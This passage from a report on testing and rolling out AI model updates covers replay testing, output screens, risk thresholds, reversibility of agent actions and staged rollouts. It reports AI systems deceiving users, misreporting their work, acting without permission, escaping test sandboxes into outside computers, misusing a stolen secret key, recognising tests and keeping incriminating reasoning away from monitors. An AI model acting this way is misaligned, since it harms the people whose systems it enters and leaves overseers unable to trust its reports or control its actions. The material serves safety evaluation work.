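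There is less evidence that the audit for new faults works. A retrospective run showed that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is a single, fairly common fault. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Even if the audit always catches a fault that appears at least ten times, a sample of this size rules out only new faults more common than about 3 per 100,000. The candidate in the running example adds 4 severe outputs per 100,000. If two separate faults each caused 2 of these, an audit like this could miss both.

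A sensible team would therefore add a margin to the forecast. Suppose its cap is 20 severe outputs and replay forecasts 6 per 100,000 exposures. If the forecast is exact, the team would reach the cap after about 333,000 exposures, or just over three days at 1% of traffic. If the true rate could be three times higher, the team can plan for about 111,000 exposures, or about one day, before it reassesses.

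### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Replaying recorded conversations avoids most of the clues that reveal a test, because the conversations are real. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of conversations from conventional test suites as tests, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The model's reasoning before it answered mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 26.8% in a suite designed to provoke scheming.

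### What replay leaves out

In each replay, the candidate writes only one answer, and the current version wrote all the earlier ones. Replay may therefore miss harm that accumulates over a conversation. If the candidate would agree a little more with a deluded user at every turn, for example, replay would test each answer in a conversation where the current version had agreed less. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their graders label only the last answer, which may not show the accumulated harm.

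No user sees the new version's answers to recorded conversations, so the team can measure how often it recommends a dangerous dose but has to guess how often someone would take it.

Old conversations may also be a poor guide to new ones. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next, though changes to the system prompt account for some of this. More capable models attract new uses. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested an extreme case by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. According to OpenAI, the average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent private data, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories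 closest to agents' work, because those chats contain hardly any such work.

When severe outputs are rare, grader errors can hide a large increase in them. Suppose a grader catches 80% of severe outputs and wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000. Per 100,000 answers, it would flag about 12 from the current version, of which 10 are false alarms, and about 15 from the candidate. A threefold rise in severe outputs would look like a rise of about 28%. So few answers are flagged that people can read them and discard the false alarms, but they won't find the severe outputs the grader missed. The check after release uses the same graders and misses the same kinds of output, so its results can closely match the forecast even when both leave out the same harm.

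The last limit is sample size. OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In an assistant with 10 million conversations a day, a fault slightly rarer than that would occur about 50 times a day.

### Estimating harm too rare for the sample

A team can measure rare harms with fewer replays by replaying more of the conversations where harm is likely, then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose a harm occurs once in a million conversations, and only in those about drug doses, which make up 0.1% of traffic. It then occurs in one of every 1,000 dose conversations, so replaying 10,000 of them should produce about ten cases. Multiplying the rate among dose conversations by their share of traffic gives the overall rate of one in a million. A uniform sample would need 10 million conversations to produce about ten cases.

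Williams and colleagues propose this as the next step for their method. They cite, among other work, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), by Rico Angell, Raghav Singhal and colleagues. Earlier, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried a related technique, importance sampling, on small language models. They searched for inputs that led to a rare output, sampled those inputs more heavily and corrected for the oversampling. This gave better estimates than extrapolating from the models' internal scores, and both approaches beat plain random sampling.

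However, the team has to know where to look. If it also replays 10,000 conversations from the other 99.9% of the traffic and one goes wrong, the estimated rate becomes about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what the dose conversations contribute to it. If none goes wrong, by the rule of three, the rate there could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, describes another method. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one the next time. For each question, the researchers estimate the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and the danger at scale comes from the few largest. The researchers predict how the largest probability grows with the number of questions, using extreme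 value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

One forecasting model takes the probability that the riskiest question draws the harm and writes it as a power of ten. The exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions is multiplied by a given amount. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of drawing the harm, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so another hundredfold increase would bring it to about 2.7. The riskiest of a million questions would then draw the harm about once in 460 answers. The team can estimate this from 10,000 questions without having seen the harm occur.

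Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry. The method assumes that later questions come from the same mix as the tested ones. It also checks only for behaviours named in advance, so it cannot find a fault nobody has thought of.

### Shadow running and reweighted logs

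A team can also use shadow running, in which the service sends live requests to both versions, shows users only the current version's answers, and stores the candidate's for grading. The requests are up to date and the candidate runs on the real service, so the kind of mismatch that probably spoiled the calculator forecast should mostly disappear. Engineers also see how fast the candidate is under real load.

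Shadow running takes extra computing power because the company has to generate two answers to every shadowed request. In the running example, shadowing 1% of traffic for 30 days would give the 3 million answers needed to search for a one-in-a-million harm. A live trial of that size would cause three cases of harm on average, but in shadow running those answers would be stored without reaching users. Graders would still have to notice them, since users can't complain about answers they never see. Like replay, shadow running tests only one answer at a time, because the user's next message replies to the current version.

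Neither method reveals what users would do. The service's logs do record what users did after the current version's answers, and off-policy evaluation tries to reuse those outcomes for the candidate. The idea is to give more weight to the logged conversations in which the current version did what the candidate would usually do. Léon Bottou and colleagues described this in 2013 for the system that places advertisements on Microsoft's Bing search engine. Each logged outcome gets the weight

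w = probability that the candidate gives this answer / probability that the current version gave it

and the weighted average of the outcomes estimates how the candidate would have done.

This works well when the system chooses among a few options. Suppose a booking assistant asks a clarifying question in a random 20% of conversations, and the candidate would ask in 60%. Bookings go wrong 1% of the time after a question and 2% of the time without one. Conversations with a question get a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and the others get 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The estimate for the candidate is

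0.2 × 3 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 2% = 1.4%

against 1.8% for the current version, and no user has met the candidate.

The weights become useless for long text. A model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the candidate gives every token 1.02 times the probability the current version did, a 500-token answer gets a weight of about 20,000. At 0.98 times, the weight is about 1/24,000. A few conversations with very large weights then determine nearly all of the average.

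The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted conversations that would be as informative as the reweighted logs. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two versions' token probabilities varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, 100,000 logged answers of 500 tokens are only as informative as about 670 equally weighted ones. At 2,000 tokens, they are less informative than a single one. Capping the weights makes the estimate less variable but pulls it towards the current version's performance, so a worse candidate can look better than it is.

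A more basic problem for safety is that the logs contain only what the current version wrote. GPT-5 had not learned to do arithmetic in its browser tool and present it as a search, so reweighting its logs could not have revealed that GPT-5.1 would do this. Off-policy evaluation suits small decisions inside an assistant, such as when to ask for confirmation, but to evaluate free text the team has to generate new answers and judge them.

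### When the test itself can do the harm

Replaying a recorded chat is harmless because it only produces text that no user sees. Replaying an agent's task with working tools can cause harm, because the new version can send an email a second time or delete a real database.

AI agents have already damaged or entered other people's systems during testing. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that an OpenAI system broke out of a secured test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's models also entered four Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation. The government learned of one June 2026 breach in September, through an email to a public mailbox.

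Even when a developer watches a test closely, detecting a problem takes time. On 20 September, a model in training that should have had no internet access got through a gap in the network and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train such models without any live internet connection.

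Replaying the conversations without tools would be safe but unrealistic, because an agent's next step depends on what its last command returned. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, the simulator generates a plausible result, and nothing happens outside the test. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

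The researchers showed a judge model the real run and the simulated run of the same task in random order and asked which was real. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The judge then chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, almost exactly what guessing would give. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so a different judge might find it easier to tell the runs apart. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with the simulated tools, OpenAI found that the rates of misaligned behaviour matched the real ones, just about within the margin of error.

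OpenAI later used the method before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, each run with both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. They flagged 34 runs by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be chance. In one of the 34, a user had asked GPT-6 Astra to look into duplicate notifications. It took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, so someone would have had to replace the key if the tools had been real.

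However, newer models are more likely to detect a simulation. In this one, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags after OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. But this filtering misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which the graders rely on to detect deception.

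### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Both changes may have had the same cause, since an agent that pushes through obstacles will also push through some that people put there on purpose. In a live trial, users would probably have noticed that the model finished more tasks before they noticed that it wasn't asking permission.

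How much harm OpenAI avoided by withholding the model depends on what it would otherwise have done. GPT-6 Astra's 34 flags in the simulation amount to 63 per 100,000 tasks. If an update doubled that rate, a full release handling a million tasks a day would add about 630 severe actions a day, and a 1% trial would add about 6. Withholding the model therefore prevents fairly little harm compared with running a careful trial. But a trial is meant to find out whether the candidate is worse, and if the tests have already answered that, the trial would teach OpenAI very little for the harm it causes.

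The most visible drawback was the delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched nearly two months after the decision to scrap the earlier release. Until then, users had to keep using a model that gave up more easily. OpenAI accepts that its stricter requirements slow releases.

A developer that withholds a model also loses information about the accuracy of its tests. If the tests miss a fault, the developer finds it after release by comparing its forecasts with real use. If the tests exaggerate a fault and the developer withholds the model, it cannot make that comparison, so it cannot learn how often its tests raise false alarms. It could recover some of this information by giving the withheld model to a few volunteers and requiring a person to approve every consequential action.

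The delay did not entirely remove the reporting problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on the replacement model, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which will make it harder to base the next decision of this kind on tests alone.

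## Checking each output before it is shown or carried out

Replay misses some faults, so a live trial will probably produce some severe outputs. Enlarging the trial slowly and rolling back quickly limit how many there are, but those that occur do their harm before anyone counts them. The developer can still prevent this harm with a screen, which checks each output after the candidate produces it and before a user reads it or a computer carries it out. Checking afterwards takes fewer resources and is usually good enough when people can easily repair the harm, but when the harm is irreversible, a late check mostly just records it.

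### One request from start to finish

Suppose a parent asks the assistant how much of a painkiller to give a small child, and the service assigns the conversation to the candidate. The candidate writes its answer to a temporary store that the parent cannot see. The screen, usually a smaller model trained to recognise harmful text, reads the question and answer and gives them a score that rises with the likelihood of harm. If the score is below a threshold, the parent sees the answer. Otherwise, the service can refuse, pass the question to a person, or have the current version reply instead.

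In the running example, the candidate handles 100,000 conversations a day and gives 6 severe answers. Suppose the screen catches 90% of severe answers and also flags 1% of ordinary ones.

| Answers a day | Flagged by the screen | Shown to users |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | about 1,000 | about 99,000 |

The screen cuts the harm tenfold, but only about 5 of the 1,000 answers it flags are severe. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take people 50 hours a day, and 5,000 hours a day at full release. Refusing to answer takes no review time, but a parent who gets no answer may guess. The current version replies in seconds and the team knows its record, so it is the natural fallback for most chat.

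The fallback's answers need screening too. The current version gives 2 severe answers per 100,000 conversations. The same questions are hard for both versions, so in the worst case both severe answers fall among the flagged requests. Users would then see 2.6 severe answers a day, more than if the candidate had never run. Screening the fallback, and refusing when both versions' answers fail, reduces the total to about 0.8 a day.

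The team also has to compare the candidate with the current version under the same screen. For example, if the screen would cut the current version's rate from 2 severe answers per 100,000 to 0.2, a candidate that shows 0.6 with the screen is worse on this measure, even though 0.6 is below the current version's unscreened rate.

A screen also lets a trial find a rare harm while exposing users to fewer cases of it. Without a screen, a trial with a 95% chance of revealing at least one case exposes users to three on average. If the screen catches 90% of cases and staff read what it flags, a trial of the same size has the same chance of revealing the harm, but only about 0.3 cases reach users on average. The screen does not reduce exposure to faults it fails to recognise.

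### Holding the answer back or checking it as it streams

Assistants usually display text while the model is still writing it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this creates a problem for safety checks that need the whole answer. If the service displays the text at once, the user reads the harmful part before the service can withdraw it, but holding the text back until the check is done makes the user wait. In timings from *ADTGuard* (2026), a model produced its first token after 0.1 seconds and its 512th after 9.6 seconds, so holding back the whole answer would mean the user sees nothing for nearly ten seconds.

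Streaming screens check the text as the model writes it. The one in *ADTGuard* increased the time to complete an answer by about 12% and the wait for the first token to 0.13 seconds. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a design that needs less computation. A small probe reads numbers the model already computes as it writes, which added less than 0.5% to the time per token.

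When harm cannot be undone, the more important measure is how much of an answer the user has read before it is cut off. The monitor built by Li and colleagues scores every token and stops the answer once it has judged a set number of them harmful. On average it needed the first 18% of the answer to do this, or about 90 tokens of a 512-token reply. Harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the harmful answers in their data, so users would have read some of them.

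*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds text back one sentence at a time. A screen checks each finished sentence while the model writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. In a simulation with answers of 16 short chunks, this added 36 milliseconds in total, compared with 576 if the model paused for every check. The screen caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers.

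Another approach, used in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) by Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, is to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are, so the screen can act before the harmful part arrives. On one benchmark, this screen stopped 92.6% of harmful answers on time and missed 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for an earlier streaming screen. However, a screen that stops an answer early has not necessarily predicted harm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared screens with human markings of where 300 answers first became unsafe, and two existing screens often intervened before that point, apparently in reaction to keywords.

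These figures probably overstate how well the screens work. The *SingProbe Technical Report* notes that in most test sets, harmful answers turn harmful near the beginning, so a screen that only reacts to the question appears to detect harm quickly. False-alarm rates also depend a lot on the traffic. SingProbe's better version flagged only 0.01% of answers to ordinary questions about mathematics, code and general knowledge, while the 7.41% rate comes from safety benchmarks full of borderline requests. A team needs the rate for its own users, which it can measure in replay.

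A screen that checks an answer as it streams cannot detect what the finished answer will leave out. For example, a dose may be correct for most children but dangerous without a warning, and the screen must pass or block the dose before the warning would appear. If drug doses come up in 0.1% of conversations, the service could hold back those answers until the full text has been checked and stream everything else. Only the users in those conversations would then wait ten seconds.

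### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more severe answers and flags more ordinary ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) give a way to choose it in *Conformal Risk Control*. The team collects n graded answers, called the calibration set. For each possible threshold, it counts the severe answers that the screen would have let through, k. It then picks the most lenient threshold for which

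(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate of severe answers shown. The added 1 allows for the next conversation, which nobody has seen yet, by assuming that it goes wrong. The method guarantees that the chance of the next user seeing a severe answer is at most α. This holds however bad the screen is, because a bad screen just ends up with a stricter threshold and more false alarms.

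Suppose the team sets α at 1 in 100,000 and replays a million conversations through the candidate, which produces about 60 severe answers. The formula allows at most 9 of them through, so the screen has to catch the other 51 or so. With fewer than 99,999 graded answers, the formula could not be satisfied even if the screen caught every severe answer, and the method would withhold everything.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the team might have drawn. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* that it may therefore not protect one particular deployment. If the true rate were 1.5 in 100,000, a million conversations would still show 9 or fewer escapes about 7% of the time. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the team could let through only 4 of the 60.

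Kotte (2026) works out how much any such method must withhold in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* If a model errs at rate μ and each error counts fully, the share is at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model that makes errors 24% of the time must withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to reach a target error rate of 10% among the remaining outputs. In the running example, the minimum is 5 answers in 100,000, but the screen flags 1,000 because it is poor at telling severe answers from ordinary ones. A better screen would therefore help far more than a larger calibration set.

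The method also requires that a stricter threshold never allows more harm. This is true if flagged answers are replaced with a harmless refusal. It can be false if they are replaced with the current version's answers, because a false alarm may then replace a harmless answer with a severely harmful one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can then miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to such cases by starting from the safest setting and loosening it only while every setting so far meets the target.

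### Why an update can break the guarantee

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration answers and the live answers are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. A new model version changes the mix. Suppose the team calibrates on a million logged answers from the current version, about 20 of them severe. The formula again allows 9 severe answers through, so the screen has to catch only 11 of the 20. If the team used a screen that lenient on the candidate, users would see 2.7 severe answers per 100,000, almost three times the target.

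Calibrating on the candidate's own replayed answers fixes this, but live traffic still differs from recorded traffic. Kotte moved calibrated thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate was above the target, and the thresholds missed the target in 14 of them. A method that adjusts the threshold as results come in failed in the same 14 cases. These shifts were more abrupt than most updates, and the adjusting method did help when the data changed gradually. However, that method requires feedback on whether each answer shown was harmful, which a chat service seldom gets.

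*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports a similar pattern for thresholds on agents' tool calls. As conditions drifted, a fixed threshold let through more violations than its budget allowed, while a recalibrated one stayed within budget. The paper recommends measuring the shift on rescored records and recalibrating before violations exceed the budget. In a live trial, the safest time to recalibrate is probably before each increase in the candidate's share of traffic.

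Prinster and colleagues also propose limiting how far the candidate may depart from the current version. For each answer, their method computes the ratio of the candidate's probability of giving it to the current version's. It rejects answers whose ratio is above a limit and samples again. As the limit rises, the system's behaviour moves from the current version's to the candidate's. The method sets the limit using only the current version's data, so nobody has to be exposed to the candidate first. Off-policy evaluation uses the same ratios, which vary wildly for long texts, so the method probably suits short outputs, such as the choice of a tool, better than long answers. It also works over repeated updates. Its guarantee keeps the risk within the target on average. Guo and colleagues strengthen this to high probability, though their guarantee holds exactly only as the number of rounds approaches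 infinity.

### When the screen and the model fail together

The 90% catch rate was measured on previously collected severe answers. An update may produce a new kind that the screen catches less often. Suppose 2 of the candidate's 6 daily severe answers are of a familiar kind and the other 4 are of a new kind caused by the update. If the screen catches 90% of the familiar ones and 30% of the new ones, users see 3 severe answers a day instead of 0.6.

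The model and the screen can also share a mistake. If both were trained on a web page that gives a wrong dose, the model will give that dose and the screen will pass it. A second screen helps only if it misses different answers. Two screens that each miss 10% of severe answers would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, leaving 0.06 severe answers a day. If they miss the same answers, 0.6 remain, and the second screen may still add false alarms. A grader that misses the same errors as the screen will not detect the screen's failures, so the screen will appear to work.

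A probe inside the model depends on the model even more directly. When SingProbe monitored freely written answers, it scored 0.65 at finding unsafe ones on the stronger of two models and 0.47 on the weaker, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. These figures are rough because the correct labels were the majority vote of three other screens. Retraining a model also changes the numbers that the probe reads, so a team would be wise to test the probe again after every update.

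The 90% assumption is optimistic for factual errors, such as a wrong dose. The same probe also estimates whether an answer contains false information. On the stronger model, it scored a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A screen that caught 90% of wrong answers with 1% false alarms would do so at least 89% of the time. For doses, a lookup in a pharmacist's reference table may be a better screen than another language model, and it is unlikely to share the model's mistakes.

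### Asking a mentor

A screen handles faults that someone has taught it to recognise. In an unfamiliar situation, it may be safer to ask a person, as the learner does in the work of Plaut and colleagues. The learner tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and is judged by how far it falls short of the mentor it asks for help. If the chance is 99.99% in every round, the average is also 99.99%, but the product over 10,000 rounds is about 37%.

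The paper proves that, in general, a learner cannot safely ask its mentor for help less and less often. The proof divides all possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and the safe action in one section gives no clue about the next. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the learner guesses there and is wrong half the time. Each wrong guess carries a risk of no more than 1 in 20,000, but there are about 450,000 of them. The learner's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

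This result does not apply if the mentor's rule is simple enough to learn and an action that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The second condition, called local generalization, requires the difference in risk to be at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The algorithm learns the rule by occasionally querying the mentor at random, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It also queries the mentor whenever the mentor has not approved the proposed action in a situation close to the present one, which limits the harm from each mistake.

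How quickly the learner can stop asking depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over T rounds, the number of questions grows roughly as

T^((4n + 1) / (4n + 2))

Ignoring constant factors, a million rounds need about 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. Language models usually represent text with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Unless a much simpler description captures what makes an answer dangerous, the guarantee requires asking in nearly every round.

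Some of the other assumptions suit chat better. The learner never has to observe whether harm occurred, which helps because developers often cannot. The proof covers a choice between two actions, which matches a screen's choice between showing an answer and withholding it. The current version could serve as the mentor because it is always available, but the guarantee would then be only that the trial does about as well as the baseline. The assumption of local generalization fits chat worst, because a small change in a message can make a safe answer dangerous.

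The probability of never giving a severe answer is a poor objective for ordinary chat, because the current version has only a 14% chance of getting through 100,000 conversations without one. The objective is better suited to acts that a team never wants to happen.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to settings where an action changes which situations come next. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that can't tell them apart without trying them has no safe way to find out on its own, but it can ask a mentor. Some earlier definitions of regret would count a learner stuck in Hell as successful, because every action there is equally good. The paper's definition instead compares the learner with a mentor who started from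 the same place and may never have entered Hell.

Under similar assumptions but without any resets, the learner's average shortfall in reward and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both shrink to zero. This setting is closer to that of an agent whose changes to a computer last. The guarantee is weaker than the earlier one in one respect, because only the average shortfall vanishes, not the total. It is also not useful for short trials, since it describes what happens as the number of rounds grows. Algorithms that keep a trial near the baseline at every round start from a known safe option instead.

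### Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

A tool call is complete before it runs, so a service can hold it for checking without interrupting a reader. Checking all of them equally would still be wasteful. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by their effect on the world outside the agent. Reading a file changes nothing, some changes have an exact reversal, and an action counts as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation costs too much. A developer could match safeguards to actions like this:

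| Action | Can someone undo it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file or search | Nothing to undo | None for this purpose |
| Edit a file or a database record | Yes, from a saved copy | Snapshot beforehand |
| Send an email or post a message | Not once someone has read it | Draft or delayed sending |
| Make a payment | Sometimes, at a cost | Approval above a set amount |
| Delete data that has no separate backup | No | Approval, or no permission at all |

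A tool's name is not enough to determine which row applies, because the same file-writing tool may harmlessly create a new file or destroy an existing one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 tools on five levels of reversibility, with rules that take account of what the agent asks the tool to do. The labels supplied with the tools differed from the researchers' draft ratings for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Neither set is an established standard, but a developer who relies on the supplied labels should expect some to be wrong.

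A snapshot saves the state of a file or database before the agent changes it. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking one before every overwrite, deletion or configuration change, and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. PocketOS lost its backups along with its data, so snapshots have to be stored where the agent cannot reach them. Restoring a snapshot can erase legitimate work done since it was taken, so it becomes less useful over time.

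*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that actually runs the agent's command, rather than simulating the tools as replay does, and then has a second model review a report of the effects. The system keeps the resulting state only if the reviewer allows it. Otherwise, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. The reviewer therefore has to do much less guessing about what a complicated command will do, but the system cannot take back a message that has already been sent outside it.

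The agent can draft a message for the user to send, or the service can hold the message for a while so that someone can cancel it. A hold works only if it lasts longer than the service takes to detect a problem. A ten-minute hold would have been too short in OpenAI's September incident, when the monitor took 15 minutes to raise the alarm.

Developers cannot count on an existing undo function. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had ways to undo outside effects such as payments. When an agent acts, it has to record the information needed to reverse the action, because that information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

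### What approval costs

Approving actions takes the user's time and attention. If an agent asks 300 times in a working session and each request takes ten seconds to read, the user spends 50 minutes on them. Many people stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave too little information, for example by showing the command to run a setup script but not what the script would do.

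*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because of fatigue or pressure to deliver, not because they have come to trust it. A product that grants wider permissions after a run of approvals may therefore remove a safeguard just when the user has stopped paying attention. Reviewers of flagged chat answers face a similar problem, because only about one in 190 of the answers they read is severe.

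*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) cites research which found that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work. Watching is a reasonable way to catch an agent that drifts off course over ten minutes, but it would not have saved a database that was lost in nine seconds.

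*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers one remedy, which is for the user to approve a plan instead of each step. On its own, this would not have helped PocketOS either, because the agent decided on the deletion only after it hit a login problem. The system would have to ask again before any irreversible action outside the plan. The request should also state what the action will change and whether the user could undo it.

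The other remedy is to ask for approval only when it matters. Waghmare and Sufi replayed their rules on recorded agent runs. In all 29 runs where they could trace a successful attack to a particular action, the rules stopped that action for approval, while a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing stopped 18. With so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules added nine requests for approval. A user who gave the agent ten tasks a day would see an extra request about once every two weeks, which is rare enough that they might read it.

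## Enlarging the trial in stages

Screening reduces the harm from each exposure, and a staged rollout limits the number of exposures. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (Mao and Bojinov, 2021) reports that LinkedIn restricts trials to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of users. After the 50% stage, the company gives the new version to everyone or withdraws it.

These percentages are largely a convention. LinkedIn staff used more than 300 different sequences in 2015, before the company standardised them (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018, *SQR*). *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* suggests testing the length of a stage experimentally instead of relying on convention. A team with a harm limit can do better by calculating how large the next stage may be.

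### What each stage can show

In the running example, the current version produces 2 severe outputs per 100,000 conversations, and the candidate produces 4 more. The table shows the effect of running each stage for one day without a screen.

| Candidate's share | Exposures | Extra severe outputs | Rarest new harm the stage would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 4 | 1 in 33,000 |
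| 5% | 500,000 | 20 | 1 in 167,000 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 40 | 1 in 333,000 |
| 25% | 2,500,000 | 100 | 1 in 833,000 |
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 200 | 1 in 1.7 million |

The last column uses the rule of three, so it assumes somebody recognises the harm. A day at 1% will show crashes, slow answers and common faults. It will probably miss a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, even though that harm would happen ten times a day after a full release.

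If the team allows 20 extra severe outputs in total, this schedule exceeds the limit on its second day. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends starting at 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours, which would cause between 20 and 80 extra severe outputs here. That pace is sensible for changes whose worst result is a clumsy answer, but it is too fast for this candidate.

The 50% stage gives the most precise comparison. If a share q of users receives the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1 / (q(1 − q)), which is about 101 at 1% and 4 at 50%. The margin of error at 50% is therefore about a fifth of that at 1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early stages should only limit damage, and that teams should not prolong them to get a clear measurement of benefit.

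Comparing the two groups can mislead if one version affects the other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) studies algorithms that learn from shared data, and recommends watching how the whole service performs as the new version's share grows. Similarly, if a new version of an assistant writes false articles that the current version later finds in a web search, both could get worse, and the difference between them would understate the harm.

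For agents, limiting what they can do may matter more than limiting their share of traffic. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several such limits, including which tools the agent can use, how many calls it can make and what data it can reach. It describes a traffic split as sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises. An agent that can change things could start with reading, then make edits that have a saved copy, and get irreversible actions last. The team should avoid enlarging permissions and traffic on the same day, because it would not know which had caused a new problem.

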